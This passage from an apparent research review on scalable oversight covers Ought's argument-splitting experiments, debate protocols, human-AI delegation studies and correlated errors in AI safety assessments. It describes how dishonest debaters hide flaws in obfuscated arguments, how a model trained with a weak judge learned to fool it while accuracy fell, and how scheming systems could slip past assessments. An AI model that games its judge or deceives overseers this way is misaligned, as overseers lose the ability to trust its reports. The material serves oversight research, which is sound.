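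In the 2019 experiments, a judge had to decide, for example, what a music reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters and so never saw the whole review. Two experts who had read it gave competing answers. One was honest, and the other tried to make a wrong answer sound plausible. The judge could ask them up to six questions. The experts again gave competing answers to each question, and a new judge chose between them under the same limits. The experts could argue as they liked, but the rules stopped them from lying about what the review said or where a quotation came from.

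Ought hadn't yet shown that this worked reliably, partly because some trees of questions never finished. The most extreme had 42 subquestions, and 22 people completed 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a verdict on the original question. Ought then had the experts agree to explore just one path through the tree. It had also hoped that participants would discover good strategies by playing, but many of their strategies depended on the rules of this game.

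### Forty-nine arguments about film reviews

For the next experiment, Ought had experts write the arguments in advance. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes how an expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and made a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false, and wrote an argument for it either way. A different expert added *rebuttals*, quotations from the review meant to undermine each step of the argument.

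Every argument came in three versions:

- At depth 0, judges saw only the claim.
- At depth 1, they saw the claim, quotations supporting it and rebuttals.
- At depth 2, the expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. Some judges saw a single subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely it was to be true if all the subclaims were.

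At depth 2, an argument had 4.2 steps on average. At least four people judged each step, and no judge was meant to see the rest of the argument. Ought then applied the weakest-link rule, accepting a claim only if every step passed. In debate, a related proposal, the judge usually reads the whole exchange.

Ought counted a step as passed if a particular estimate from the judges, such as the median or one close to the lowest, reached a threshold. It chose the estimate and the threshold after seeing the data, separately for each depth, so that the method accepted as many true claims as possible while more than 80% of the claims it accepted were true.

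| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

(Ought restricted its main analysis to 49 arguments with enough judgements, but the counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to all 51.)

The judges at depth 0 had no evidence, and when they had to guess true or false, they were right about only 20 of the 51 claims. An accuracy of 0.55 at that depth therefore shows how much one can gain just by fitting the settings to the results. Accuracy was higher at depths 1 and 2, but the two are too close to separate. Depth 1 gave 33 correct verdicts out of 51 and depth 2 gave 34 out of 49, although depth 2 took about four and a half times as many judgements. Some judges at depth 2 also had more text to read.

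Ought applied three pairs of settings to the same depth-2 judgements and showed how much the results depend on the settings. *Precision* is the share of accepted claims that were true, and *recall* is the share of true claims that the method accepted.

| Estimate used for each step | Needed to pass | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the lowest (1st percentile) | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
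| 25th percentile | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Median | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51, since 25 of the 49 claims were false. The median setting was barely more accurate.

The settings matter so much because the judges disagreed widely about the same steps and tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate was above 50% even for most of the false claims. Using the lowest estimate corrects for this by letting one sceptical judge reject a step, and with it the whole claim. An argument at depth 2 gets about 32 judgements, and nearly all of them must be favourable for a true claim to be accepted, which is why even the best setting accepted fewer than half of the true claims. This also makes a claim's chances depend on how many people judged it, and Ought didn't keep that number constant.

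### What a single step leaves out

Ought reviewed the errors made with the middle setting and counted nine false claims accepted and 12 true claims rejected. In eight of the nine false claims, judges had overlooked that some of the necessary evidence was missing.

One false claim was that a film is about a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats". Someone who sees only these words could reasonably picture teenagers. The rest of the review makes clear that the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, for instance by mentioning that one of them is a college graduate. But the rebuttal could quote only about 200 characters, and no passage that short corrected the impression. In the general pattern Ought describes, the false claim looks more than 60% likely given the quotation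 alone and less than 10% likely given the whole review.

Many steps were also still too complex for the judges. In one, an expert claimed that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Together they seem to support the claim, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The writer of the rebuttal couldn't point out this gap because the rules allowed only quotations from the review, which doesn't discuss the expert's argument. Ought proposed letting people write rebuttals in their own words and dividing such steps further.

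True claims often failed because the evidence was spread over a whole paragraph. One review describes a woman who puts up with a racist at work, a driver blowing smoke in a traffic jam and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. The sympathy builds over the paragraph, but no single sentence is strong evidence that the film is good. Ought hoped that larger trees could capture such cases, but more steps would also mean more chances to reject a true claim under the weakest-link rule.

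The design has two other limitations. Ought's own staff wrote the arguments and chose claims that suited depth-2 trees, so results might be worse for other claims. The experiment also had no comparison group of judges who read a whole argument at once, so one can't tell how many errors came from dividing the argument and how many from relying on short quotations.

### Books and subquestions

Experiments with language models were more successful, though on tasks that are easier to divide. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A simple program cut the book into sections, and the model summarised each section, then summarised groups of those summaries until only one was left. People wrote example summaries and chose the better of two summaries of the same section or group, so they never had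 to read the whole book. This made each piece of training data more than 50 times cheaper.

The summaries matched the quality of human ones for about 5% of books. They usually contained important events but often left out important details or missed the broader context. For Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, the best-rated summary from a version trained only to imitate people mentions a woman called Laura with breast cancer but not Obama's health care law. Someone who has only the summaries can notice a detail that seems out of place and trace it back to the original passage. But if every lower summary leaves something out, they can't tell from what they see that it is missing.

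Wu and colleagues only partly isolated the pieces. When the model summarised a later section, they also gave it as many earlier summaries as would fit, because later passages often make no sense without that context.

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, measured what is lost when a model answers subquestions in isolation. They gave a model from the Claude 1.3 family 1,200 multiple-choice questions and compared three ways of reasoning: working in ordinary steps, writing and answering subquestions in one context, and answering each subquestion in a separate context without seeing the original question. To test whether the model used its written reasoning, they inserted mistakes into it and counted how often the answer changed. They also measured how much accuracy fell when the prompt contained something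 misleading, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer.

| Way of reasoning | Accuracy | Answer changed by inserted mistakes | Effect of misleading prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steps | 86.0% | 9.6% | −11.3 points |
| Subquestions, one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | −16.0 points |
| Subquestions, separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | −3.6 points |

Answering the subquestions in separate contexts lowered accuracy by about four points, but it made the answer depend more on the written reasoning and largely protected the model from misleading prompts. Writing subquestions without isolating them didn't protect it. When the answer depends more on the reasoning, checking that reasoning is more useful to an overseer, but a wrong subanswer is also more likely to spoil the result. The model tested is now several generations old. No people checked the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show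 whether the subquestions would have helped an overseer.

### People and models together in 2026

Two studies in 2026 tested whether people and models make better judgements together. Both used subtask delegation, in which a model splits a question into subtasks, answers those it is confident about and leaves the others to a person. Participants saw all the subtasks of a question, so these experiments test the effect of dividing the work more than the effect of seeing only part of a question.

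*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people recruited online. The model was right on 68.9% of questions and the majority of the people on 49.9%. Choosing between their answers by confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which questions those were.

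Delegation was tried only on questions where the model was least confident, and its effect varied enormously:

| Questions | Change in accuracy with delegation |
|---|---|
| QuALITY (long texts) | +25 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | +18 points |
| FACTS Search (facts to look up) | +10 points |
| Three tests of deception detection | 0 |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science) | −41.7 points |

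These figures come from very few questions. Xu and colleagues used the least confident tenth of most datasets, or only about 15 questions from GPQA Diamond, so the 41.7-point drop represents about six questions at most.

The failure on deception is more informative because the subtasks explain it. When people had to decide whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the model split the gardening advice into subtasks. None of them involved checking whether the AI was deceiving anyone, so people could answer them all correctly without addressing the original question. This is a more serious problem than a lost pronoun or a missing quotation, because the decomposition left out what the overseer was supposed to judge.

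In October, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, reported a larger study with 416 people and 3,957 questions, including whether an agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was lying. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted. Delegation to and from a Gemini model raised the groups' accuracy from 62.5% to 64.5%. Dividing the questions by whether Gemini alone had been right gives a different picture:

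| Gemini's own answer | Share of questions | People alone | People with delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 63% | 78% | 89% |
| Wrong | 37% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| All questions | 100% | 62.5% | 64.5% |

With delegation, people agreed with Gemini more often, whether it was right or wrong. Since Gemini was right more often than not, their average accuracy improved, but they corrected fewer of its mistakes. Someone who always knew whether to trust the people or Gemini would reach 76.6% accuracy with unaided people but only about 71% with delegation. An overseer needs people mainly for the questions Gemini gets wrong, so by that standard delegation made oversight worse.

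On one of the datasets, the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people were mostly reviewing its answers. Xu and colleagues, who gave people about 20% of the subtasks, didn't find that delegation helped only when the model was right. But other differences between the studies could also explain the difference in results, and Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't establish that delegation caused the change.

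Showing people an AI's suggested answers caused the same problem as delegation. When people saw a Claude Sonnet model's three most likely answers, their accuracy on questions that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Choosing between the human and AI answers afterwards didn't make up for it. Across 260 combinations of datasets and methods, even the best rule for choosing did 0.3 points worse on average than always using the more accurate source.

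### When the system is stronger than its judges

To test oversight of systems that know more than people, researchers need questions that are hard for the judges but have known answers. Ought made its questions artificially hard by hiding the text from the judges. That was a sensible way to start, but the judges could rely on the quotations being real. Someone overseeing an AI system's research might have no evidence they could rely on in the same way, because the raw data could be as hard to understand as the conclusions.

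Accuracy on a fixed set of arguments is also little guide to how well a method works against an opponent who can choose what to argue. At its best setting, Ought's method accepted one of 25 false claims. If the true rate is 4% and a system can prepare 50 independent false arguments, there is an 87% chance that at least one would pass. A system that could predict the judges' reactions would present only that one. People wrote the false arguments in Ought's experiment, so the results don't measure how many would pass if a much stronger system wrote them.

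The poor results are also limited evidence, because they come from a few dozen arguments, short sessions and people with little practice. Ought expected deeper trees to work on a wider range of claims and hoped to progress to depth 5 and whole collections of books. The later posts that Ought lists moved on to forecasting, a research assistant called Elicit and process supervision. Ought's experiment compared only depths 1 and 2, so it cannot show whether accuracy would keep rising with depth.

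Shi and colleagues' results are more relevant to stronger systems than the small average gain suggests, although they say their experiments can't establish how people would work with superhuman models. Their participants copied mistakes from models that were only about as accurate as the participants themselves. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but the ones it did make would probably be harder to spot, and people would have more reason to trust the model.

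Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice, and giving them evidence or tests instead of answers. For the login repair, a reviewer would get a test to try on the page (a request with no password field) instead of a list of subtasks that the model had already marked as done.

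## Why correct parts can add up to a wrong conclusion

Even if every judge sees one part clearly and judges it sensibly, someone still has to combine the verdicts, and the combined verdict can be wrong. Checks for misuse have the same problem. Requests that are harmless individually can be harmful together, so checking each request separately can give a different result from checking the whole series.

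### Three judges and a contract

A court should hold a defendant liable for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Suppose three judges vote like this:

| | Valid contract? | Contract broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but separate majorities find that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it and that the defendant isn't liable. The defendant therefore loses if the court votes on the two premises, but wins if it votes directly on the conclusion. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, take the case from legal scholarship and call the general problem the *discursive dilemma*.

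In a more extreme example of theirs, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different premise, so a majority accepts every premise by two votes to one, yet all three oppose the purchase. Similarly, if ten reviewers applied a ten-point rubric and each found a different criterion unmet, every criterion would pass by nine votes to one, although all ten would reject the work.

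The designer of a panel therefore affects the outcome by choosing what the panel votes on. When each judge sees only one part, as in Ought's experiment with the weakest-link rule, the panel can vote only on the parts, so nobody can find out whether people who had read everything would have rejected the whole.

List and Pettit prove that no voting rule can solve this if it must accept any combination of consistent individual views, treat all judges alike, and give the same result for the same pattern of votes whatever the question. Any such rule will sometimes produce group judgements that are incomplete, contradict each other, or leave out something that follows from them.

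A panel has to give up one of these requirements. It can let one person decide, vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows, or require a larger majority. With *k* questions, a threshold of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes rules out contradictions. The contract case has three questions, so more than two-thirds of the judges must agree, which means all three judges. They aren't unanimous on any question, so the court would reach no verdict.

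Mongin (2012) argues that the court's problem and the general dilemma are distinct and need separate theories. The distinction also matters to evaluators, because one who needs only a pass or fail can choose a procedure and accept its result, but publishing both the criterion results and an overall verdict may mean publishing a contradiction.

Neither way of voting is always more accurate. Suppose three judges are each right about each premise 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When both premises are true, voting on the premises accepts the conclusion 80% of the time, and voting on the conclusion accepts it 70% of the time. When one premise is false, voting on the premises wrongly accepts the conclusion 9% of the time, and voting on the conclusion does so 7% of the time. A panel that votes on criteria would therefore approve more good work and slightly more bad work. If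 the work is a login repair that might leave a security hole open, the extra wrong approvals could matter more than the extra correct ones.

### Debating one contested part

A panel that votes on every part of a very long argument needs many votes. *AI debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to avoid most of them. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a person judges who is right. In the recursive version, one debater splits the answer into subclaims, the other picks one to challenge, and they split that one again until they reach a question simple enough for the person to judge.

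*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The debater who wrote the code traces through the function, and the critic challenges one step, a call to a library. The debater cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. The judge now has to check only a version number. If every claim splits into ten subclaims and the debate goes four levels down, there are 10,000 claims at the bottom, and the judge looks at one of them.

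This works only if the honest debater can tell which subclaim is false. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that the honest debater often can't. They had people debate physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could build a long argument for a wrong answer in which neither side could locate the mistake. They call these *obfuscated arguments*. The honest debater can say only that there must be a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. The judge can hardly tell the two arguments apart, because any step the judge checks is correct in the sound argument and almost certainly correct in the flawed one.

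For example, a computer can quickly show that a very large number is not prime, but if the number is the product of two large primes, no known method can find those primes in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ten ranges and assert that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of the ten assertions is false, but neither can tell which, and splitting the ranges further doesn't help.

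Checking a random sample of steps can easily miss a flaw. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 10% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a large argument only if it is still small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it contains many flaws.

### Betting on where the flaw is

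Prover-estimator debate builds on the idea of robustness. The *prover* splits a claim into subclaims, and the *estimator* gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. At the bottom a person decides. The prover earns more the further off the estimator was, but only after naming the right direction. (There are similar rewards on the way down for catching probabilities that don't fit together.)

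In the example of the ten ranges, suppose exactly one assertion is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever assertion the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw again at the next level, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw, and the estimator never has to find it.

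Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win and that an estimator can hold off a dishonest one on average. The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The honest prover knows the answer to every subclaim in its own argument.
- The person at the bottom judges correctly.
- Each claim splits into only a few subclaims. The bound on the estimator's computation includes the factor 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, which is about 33,000 for five subclaims and over a billion for ten.
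- The honest argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion.

To make the last assumption exact, suppose each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, however the mistakes are related. For example, suppose 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion follows the majority. About 15 of the 60 favourable studies would have to be flawed to overturn it. If those 15 were a random quarter of the 60, each favourable study would have a 25% chance of being flawed and the conclusion would certainly change, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies were favourable, one flaw would be enough to overturn the conclusion, and ρ would be 50.

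An all-must-pass argument with ten parts has a ρ of 10, because any one of the ten can make it fail, so the weakest-link rule fits the method badly. If a true claim has no stable argument, the estimator can defeat any argument for it by doubting every part a little, and the protocol rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safe way to fail. They suggest using a program to check mathematical proofs, where one wrong step invalidates the whole proof, and debate for claims that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence. In the login repair, the prover would have to supply enough overlapping tests that doubt about any one of them would barely affect the conclusion.

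The proof also shows only that a good enough estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it needs the true answers, so nobody can run it, and developers would have to hope that training finds such an estimator. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and a version dated July 2026 corrects it.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same problems. The second debater either challenges a subclaim or objects that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. If the objection is correct, the first debater loses. If the debaters have agreed to allow a ρ of no more than 4, the argument with ten ranges fails immediately, without anyone having to find a factor.

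If the argument isn't too sensitive to a few false subclaims, random challenges are enough to catch a lie. Suppose the first debater says two-thirds of the published papers support a claim, but at most half do. The debater has then misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of the papers the debater called favourable. A random challenge to one of these favourable papers therefore has at least a 25% chance of finding a false description. Over three such levels, the chance is at least 1 in 64 per debate, so about 190 debates would catch the lie with 95% probability. With 99 subclaims at every level, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 claims.

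Li and colleagues prove that this holds for each question separately, whereas the earlier guarantee held only on average. They also prove that any protocol needing substantially fewer checks would have to use some knowledge of how people judge, rather than treat human judgement as a black box that answers questions.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) proposes a similar objection for grading difficult answers. A critic can either point to a flaw that someone can check within a fixed budget or object that the answer leaves out too much for anyone to check it within that budget.

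### What happened when people and models judged debates

The four experiments below, all from 2026, tested simpler kinds of debate that did not follow an argument down through levels of subclaims. They therefore test whether judges benefit from hearing an opponent, not whether the recursive protocols work.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. People chose between two statements before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single adviser argue for one side didn't help. The low starting point was partly deliberate, because about half of the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Still, their final accuracy was not far above the 50% expected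 from guessing. Results were mixed when AI models were the judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be chance.

Style can also decide a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about who had committed a crime in a detective story. In most of them, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing of the evidence to sway the reader. These tactics moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2), whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent person. The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, since the researchers kept only manipulated versions that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict. But training a debater to win would similarly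 select for tricks that work.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the verdicts by 7 to 16 points of macro-F1 in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. With only five pairings, this pattern is still a hypothesis. Further rounds of rebuttal added nothing, which suggests that one good objection was enough to settle these problems. A large safety argument might need many rounds to get from a general objection to something a person can check.

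In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7% and kept accuracy high for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. But the critic needed a word limit. In early runs without one, it wrote ever longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length.

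### Ten studies that share an assumption

In both debate and panels, the verdict on a claim is based on verdicts on its parts. In a safety assessment, the parts are usually uncertain, and their errors may be related. In the AISI paper *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that a developer could therefore release a dangerous system even if every study it relied on was sound.

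Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on whether the next generation of AI is safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not *scheming* (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming themselves.

Researchers have to measure a powerful system's safety indirectly, because they can't put it in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. They use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much they can infer about the real system from the results. People are systematically bad at some of these judgements.

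Splitting an assessment into subtasks doesn't remove the need for judgement. One subtask might be to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misbehaving model is to the next system. Experts could disagree about that as much as about the original question. Debate and similar methods, however, rely on a person being able to give clear and correct answers to the smallest subtasks.

Combining the results of subtasks is difficult because their uncertainties are correlated. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Human reviewers share biases, and studies share methods and assumptions. Some of these correlations are hard to see. Existing oversight methods mostly combine subtasks as steps in a deduction and have no good way to account for them. So individual studies can be right, with honestly stated uncertainty, and still add up to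 an overconfident assessment.

In most sciences, later results would expose the error, but here the first clear sign of it might be a dangerous system already in use.

Studies that share an assumption can be far more likely to all be wrong than studies whose errors are independent. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of reporting an unsafe system as safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten make this error is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Now suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how such systems behave, the assumption has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten make the error if it is. The chance that all ten are wrong is then at least 5%, about 500,000 times higher.

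| | Independent errors | One shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A given study misleads | 20% | 20% |
| Two given studies both mislead | 4% | 7.4% |
| All ten mislead | 0.00001% | 5% |
| All twenty mislead, if ten more studies follow | practically zero | 5% |

In the second column, each study has a 16% chance of misleading when the assumption is true, which keeps its overall risk at 20%. Comparing the studies in pairs would show a correlation of only about 0.2, which is easy to miss in a small sample. Testing the assumption would reduce the 5% risk that it is false, but adding more studies of the same kind would make the assessment look stronger without reducing that risk.

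If the system had a 50% chance of being unsafe before the studies, and a safe system always gets a favourable report, ten favourable reports leave a 4.8% chance that it is unsafe. A reader who assumed the studies were independent would put that chance at one in ten million.

Looking only at pairs can also miss a link completely, as Bowkis and colleagues point out. For example, two fair coin tosses and a record of whether they match give three results. Any two of these are independent, yet knowing two is enough to determine the third.

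The corrected definition of stability allows for correlated errors by assuming the worst of all the ways the mistakes could be related. If all ten studies are favourable and the conclusion follows the majority, at least six studies must be wrong to reverse it, so ρ is 10/6. With a 20% risk of error in each study, the conclusion could be wrong as much as 33% of the time. This is a safe upper limit, but it isn't a useful estimate of the risk, which a safety assessment needs.

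Adding AI judges to a panel can help very little when they make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten possible three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports that a panel of three stronger models repeated 82 of 83 confident errors by another judge. Some of those may be errors in the answer key, since judges may also agree because they are right.

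### What might help

Bowkis and colleagues concede that decomposition is still useful if each subtask is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true of safety research. Easier subtasks also solve only part of the problem, because ten correct judgements can still rest on a shared assumption that nobody was asked to judge.

An agent could pick out a few key papers, which would leave fewer links to account for, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues instead propose that an agent periodically produce a few *new* pieces of research that capture the findings of a large collection. Another agent would try to predict the collection's conclusions from the new work alone, and the score would be how well it did. People could then check a small number of results thoroughly. However, a flaw shared by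 the whole collection could still go undetected, because the score rewards agreement with the collection's conclusions whether or not they are true.

Their other proposals deal with correlation more directly. Researchers could test whether agents can forecast groups of related events, where treating the events as independent would show up as an error. They could also develop oversight methods that account for correlations and try them with non-experts on problems experts can grade. Safety engineers already use Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record which pieces of evidence depend on which, but these can include only the links someone has thought of. To address the links no one has thought of, Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them.

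## Whole projects and jobs compared with their parts

Evaluators mostly test agents on tasks lasting hours or days, so a company deciding whether to give an agent a six-month software project usually has to judge from shorter work. Whether results on short tasks predict performance on the whole project depends on how cleanly the project divides into such tasks, and people who study AI progress disagree about that.

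### Whether long projects are easier to divide

In early 2026, Cotra argued on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that longer tasks are easier to divide. An hour spent debugging one failing test is hard to divide because each action depends on what the programmer has just seen. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, has recognisable parts, but whoever writes the game logic soon needs to know how the graphics work. A month's work on an online shop is much easier to divide, because one person can build the checkout while another builds the inventory page, and a written design can describe how the two fit together.

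If this is right, few year-long projects are single tasks in the way that fixing a simple bug is a single hour-long task. Cotra compares large software projects to a school maths test with 100 questions, which is really 100 thirty-second tasks. In the extreme case, agents that consistently finish 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size. Some agents would spend their 80 hours dividing up the work and others would do the parts, with records good enough that no agent had to understand the whole project.

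Cotra doubts that this would fully work. People on a project benefit from a sense of the bigger picture that lists of tasks don't capture. Dividing a six-month project so precisely that nobody needs that sense might take two months. That is about 350 working hours, more than four times what an 80-hour agent can manage, so the planning would have to be divided too. Wentworth raises the same objection to factored cognition on a smaller scale.

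She still thinks it might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, because agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more records than human teams do. Agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take one person weeks or months. But both had very exact specifications, so people had already done much of the thinking about what to build.

In the 2025 essay *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, asked why people were still writing their own emails. At the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet led METR's chart with a time horizon of about an hour, and most emails take less time than that to write.

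Part of the answer is that METR had measured the horizon at 50% success and mostly on software. But the essay also argues that real tasks are hard to separate from their context. To answer an email about a possible job, an AI has to know whether the person wants the job and when they are free. To follow up on a conversation about a project, it has to know what the participants said. An AI could easily access a calendar, but it could learn about conversations only if someone regularly recorded them, which would raise privacy and security problems.

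In the same essay, Epoch AI calls it absurd to conclude that an AI that could do every one-second task should be able to do every job, even though any job can in principle be cut into one-second pieces. Its reasons are that each piece would depend on a lot of context and that nobody could easily tell which piece had caused a failure.

The two positions are compatible. A year-long project might divide into three-week pieces even if none of those pieces divides into ten-minute ones. Software projects also keep much of their context in files that an agent can read, while in an office more of it exists only in people's heads. An agent with a longer time horizon would still lack context it was never given, such as what happened at a meeting.

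### One person's time or a team's

A colleague whom Cotra calls Tom proposed measuring a project's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the time one person would need alone. Suppose that one person must spend 40 hours designing an online shop, and that people can then build its parts at the same time, with each part taking 20 hours.

| | Shop with 6 parts | Shop with 60 parts |
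|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 160 hours | 1,240 hours |
| A large team | 60 hours | 60 hours |
| Chance that every part is right, at 95% each | 74% | 5% |

The second shop is almost eight times as long as the first in one person's time, but equally long in the team's time. The two measures had been very similar on METR's tasks because the longest took people about 20 hours, but they could diverge quickly for longer tasks. If team time is the better measure, an agent's horizon in one person's hours could start to grow faster than exponentially without any sudden change in the agent. This was one reason Cotra found it hard to put an upper limit on what agents would be able to do by the end of 2026.

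Team time leaves out the number of parts that can go wrong, which is shown in the last row of the table. The larger shop has ten times as many, so it is harder than the smaller one unless someone finds and repairs the faulty parts. The example also assumes that the design is equally hard for both shops and that joining the parts takes no time, though the latter is unlikely with 60 parts.

One could instead measure how long each worker has to stay on a project before somebody else can take over from written notes. Ought's relay tested ten-minute turns, which were too short for most of its problems. If people could finish a project in one-week turns, agents with a one-week horizon might finish it too, even if the whole project took thousands of hours. The handovers would add work, though, and for some projects they could take more work than the project itself.

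### Code that passes its tests

An automatic score can miss parts of even a one- or two-hour task. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared two ways of scoring the same software changes. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' developers between 20 minutes and four hours each, averaging 1.3 hours. One score came from tests the developers had written, which the agent couldn't see. The other came from METR's researchers, who read each change in full and decided whether the project could accept it without substantial extra work.

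The agent passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR reviewed 15 changes by hand, and none was ready to accept. The table gives the share of changes with each kind of problem.

| Problem | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
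| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with the code's quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the main function, the changes that passed the tests had about as many problems as the ones that failed, although four changes are too few to say much. The developers' tests were meant to check only whether the code worked. In the login repair, such tests would check that the page refuses an empty password, but not whether the changelog or the user guide was updated. The agent was therefore moderately good at one part and poor at the others, and one missing part was enough for METR to reject the change.

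A rejected change could still be useful. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of the four changes that passed the tests, about a third of the 1.3 hours that people had taken on the average task. If those estimates are right, and if reviewing the agent's work takes little time, an agent could score zero on whole changes and still save a developer most of the work. METR calls the estimates very rough, and the researchers who made them were not the projects' developers.

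METR (2026) addressed that weakness in March by asking four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 changes by five AI models. The maintainers, who decide what goes into their projects, were not told who had written the changes. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that scores changes with automated tests.

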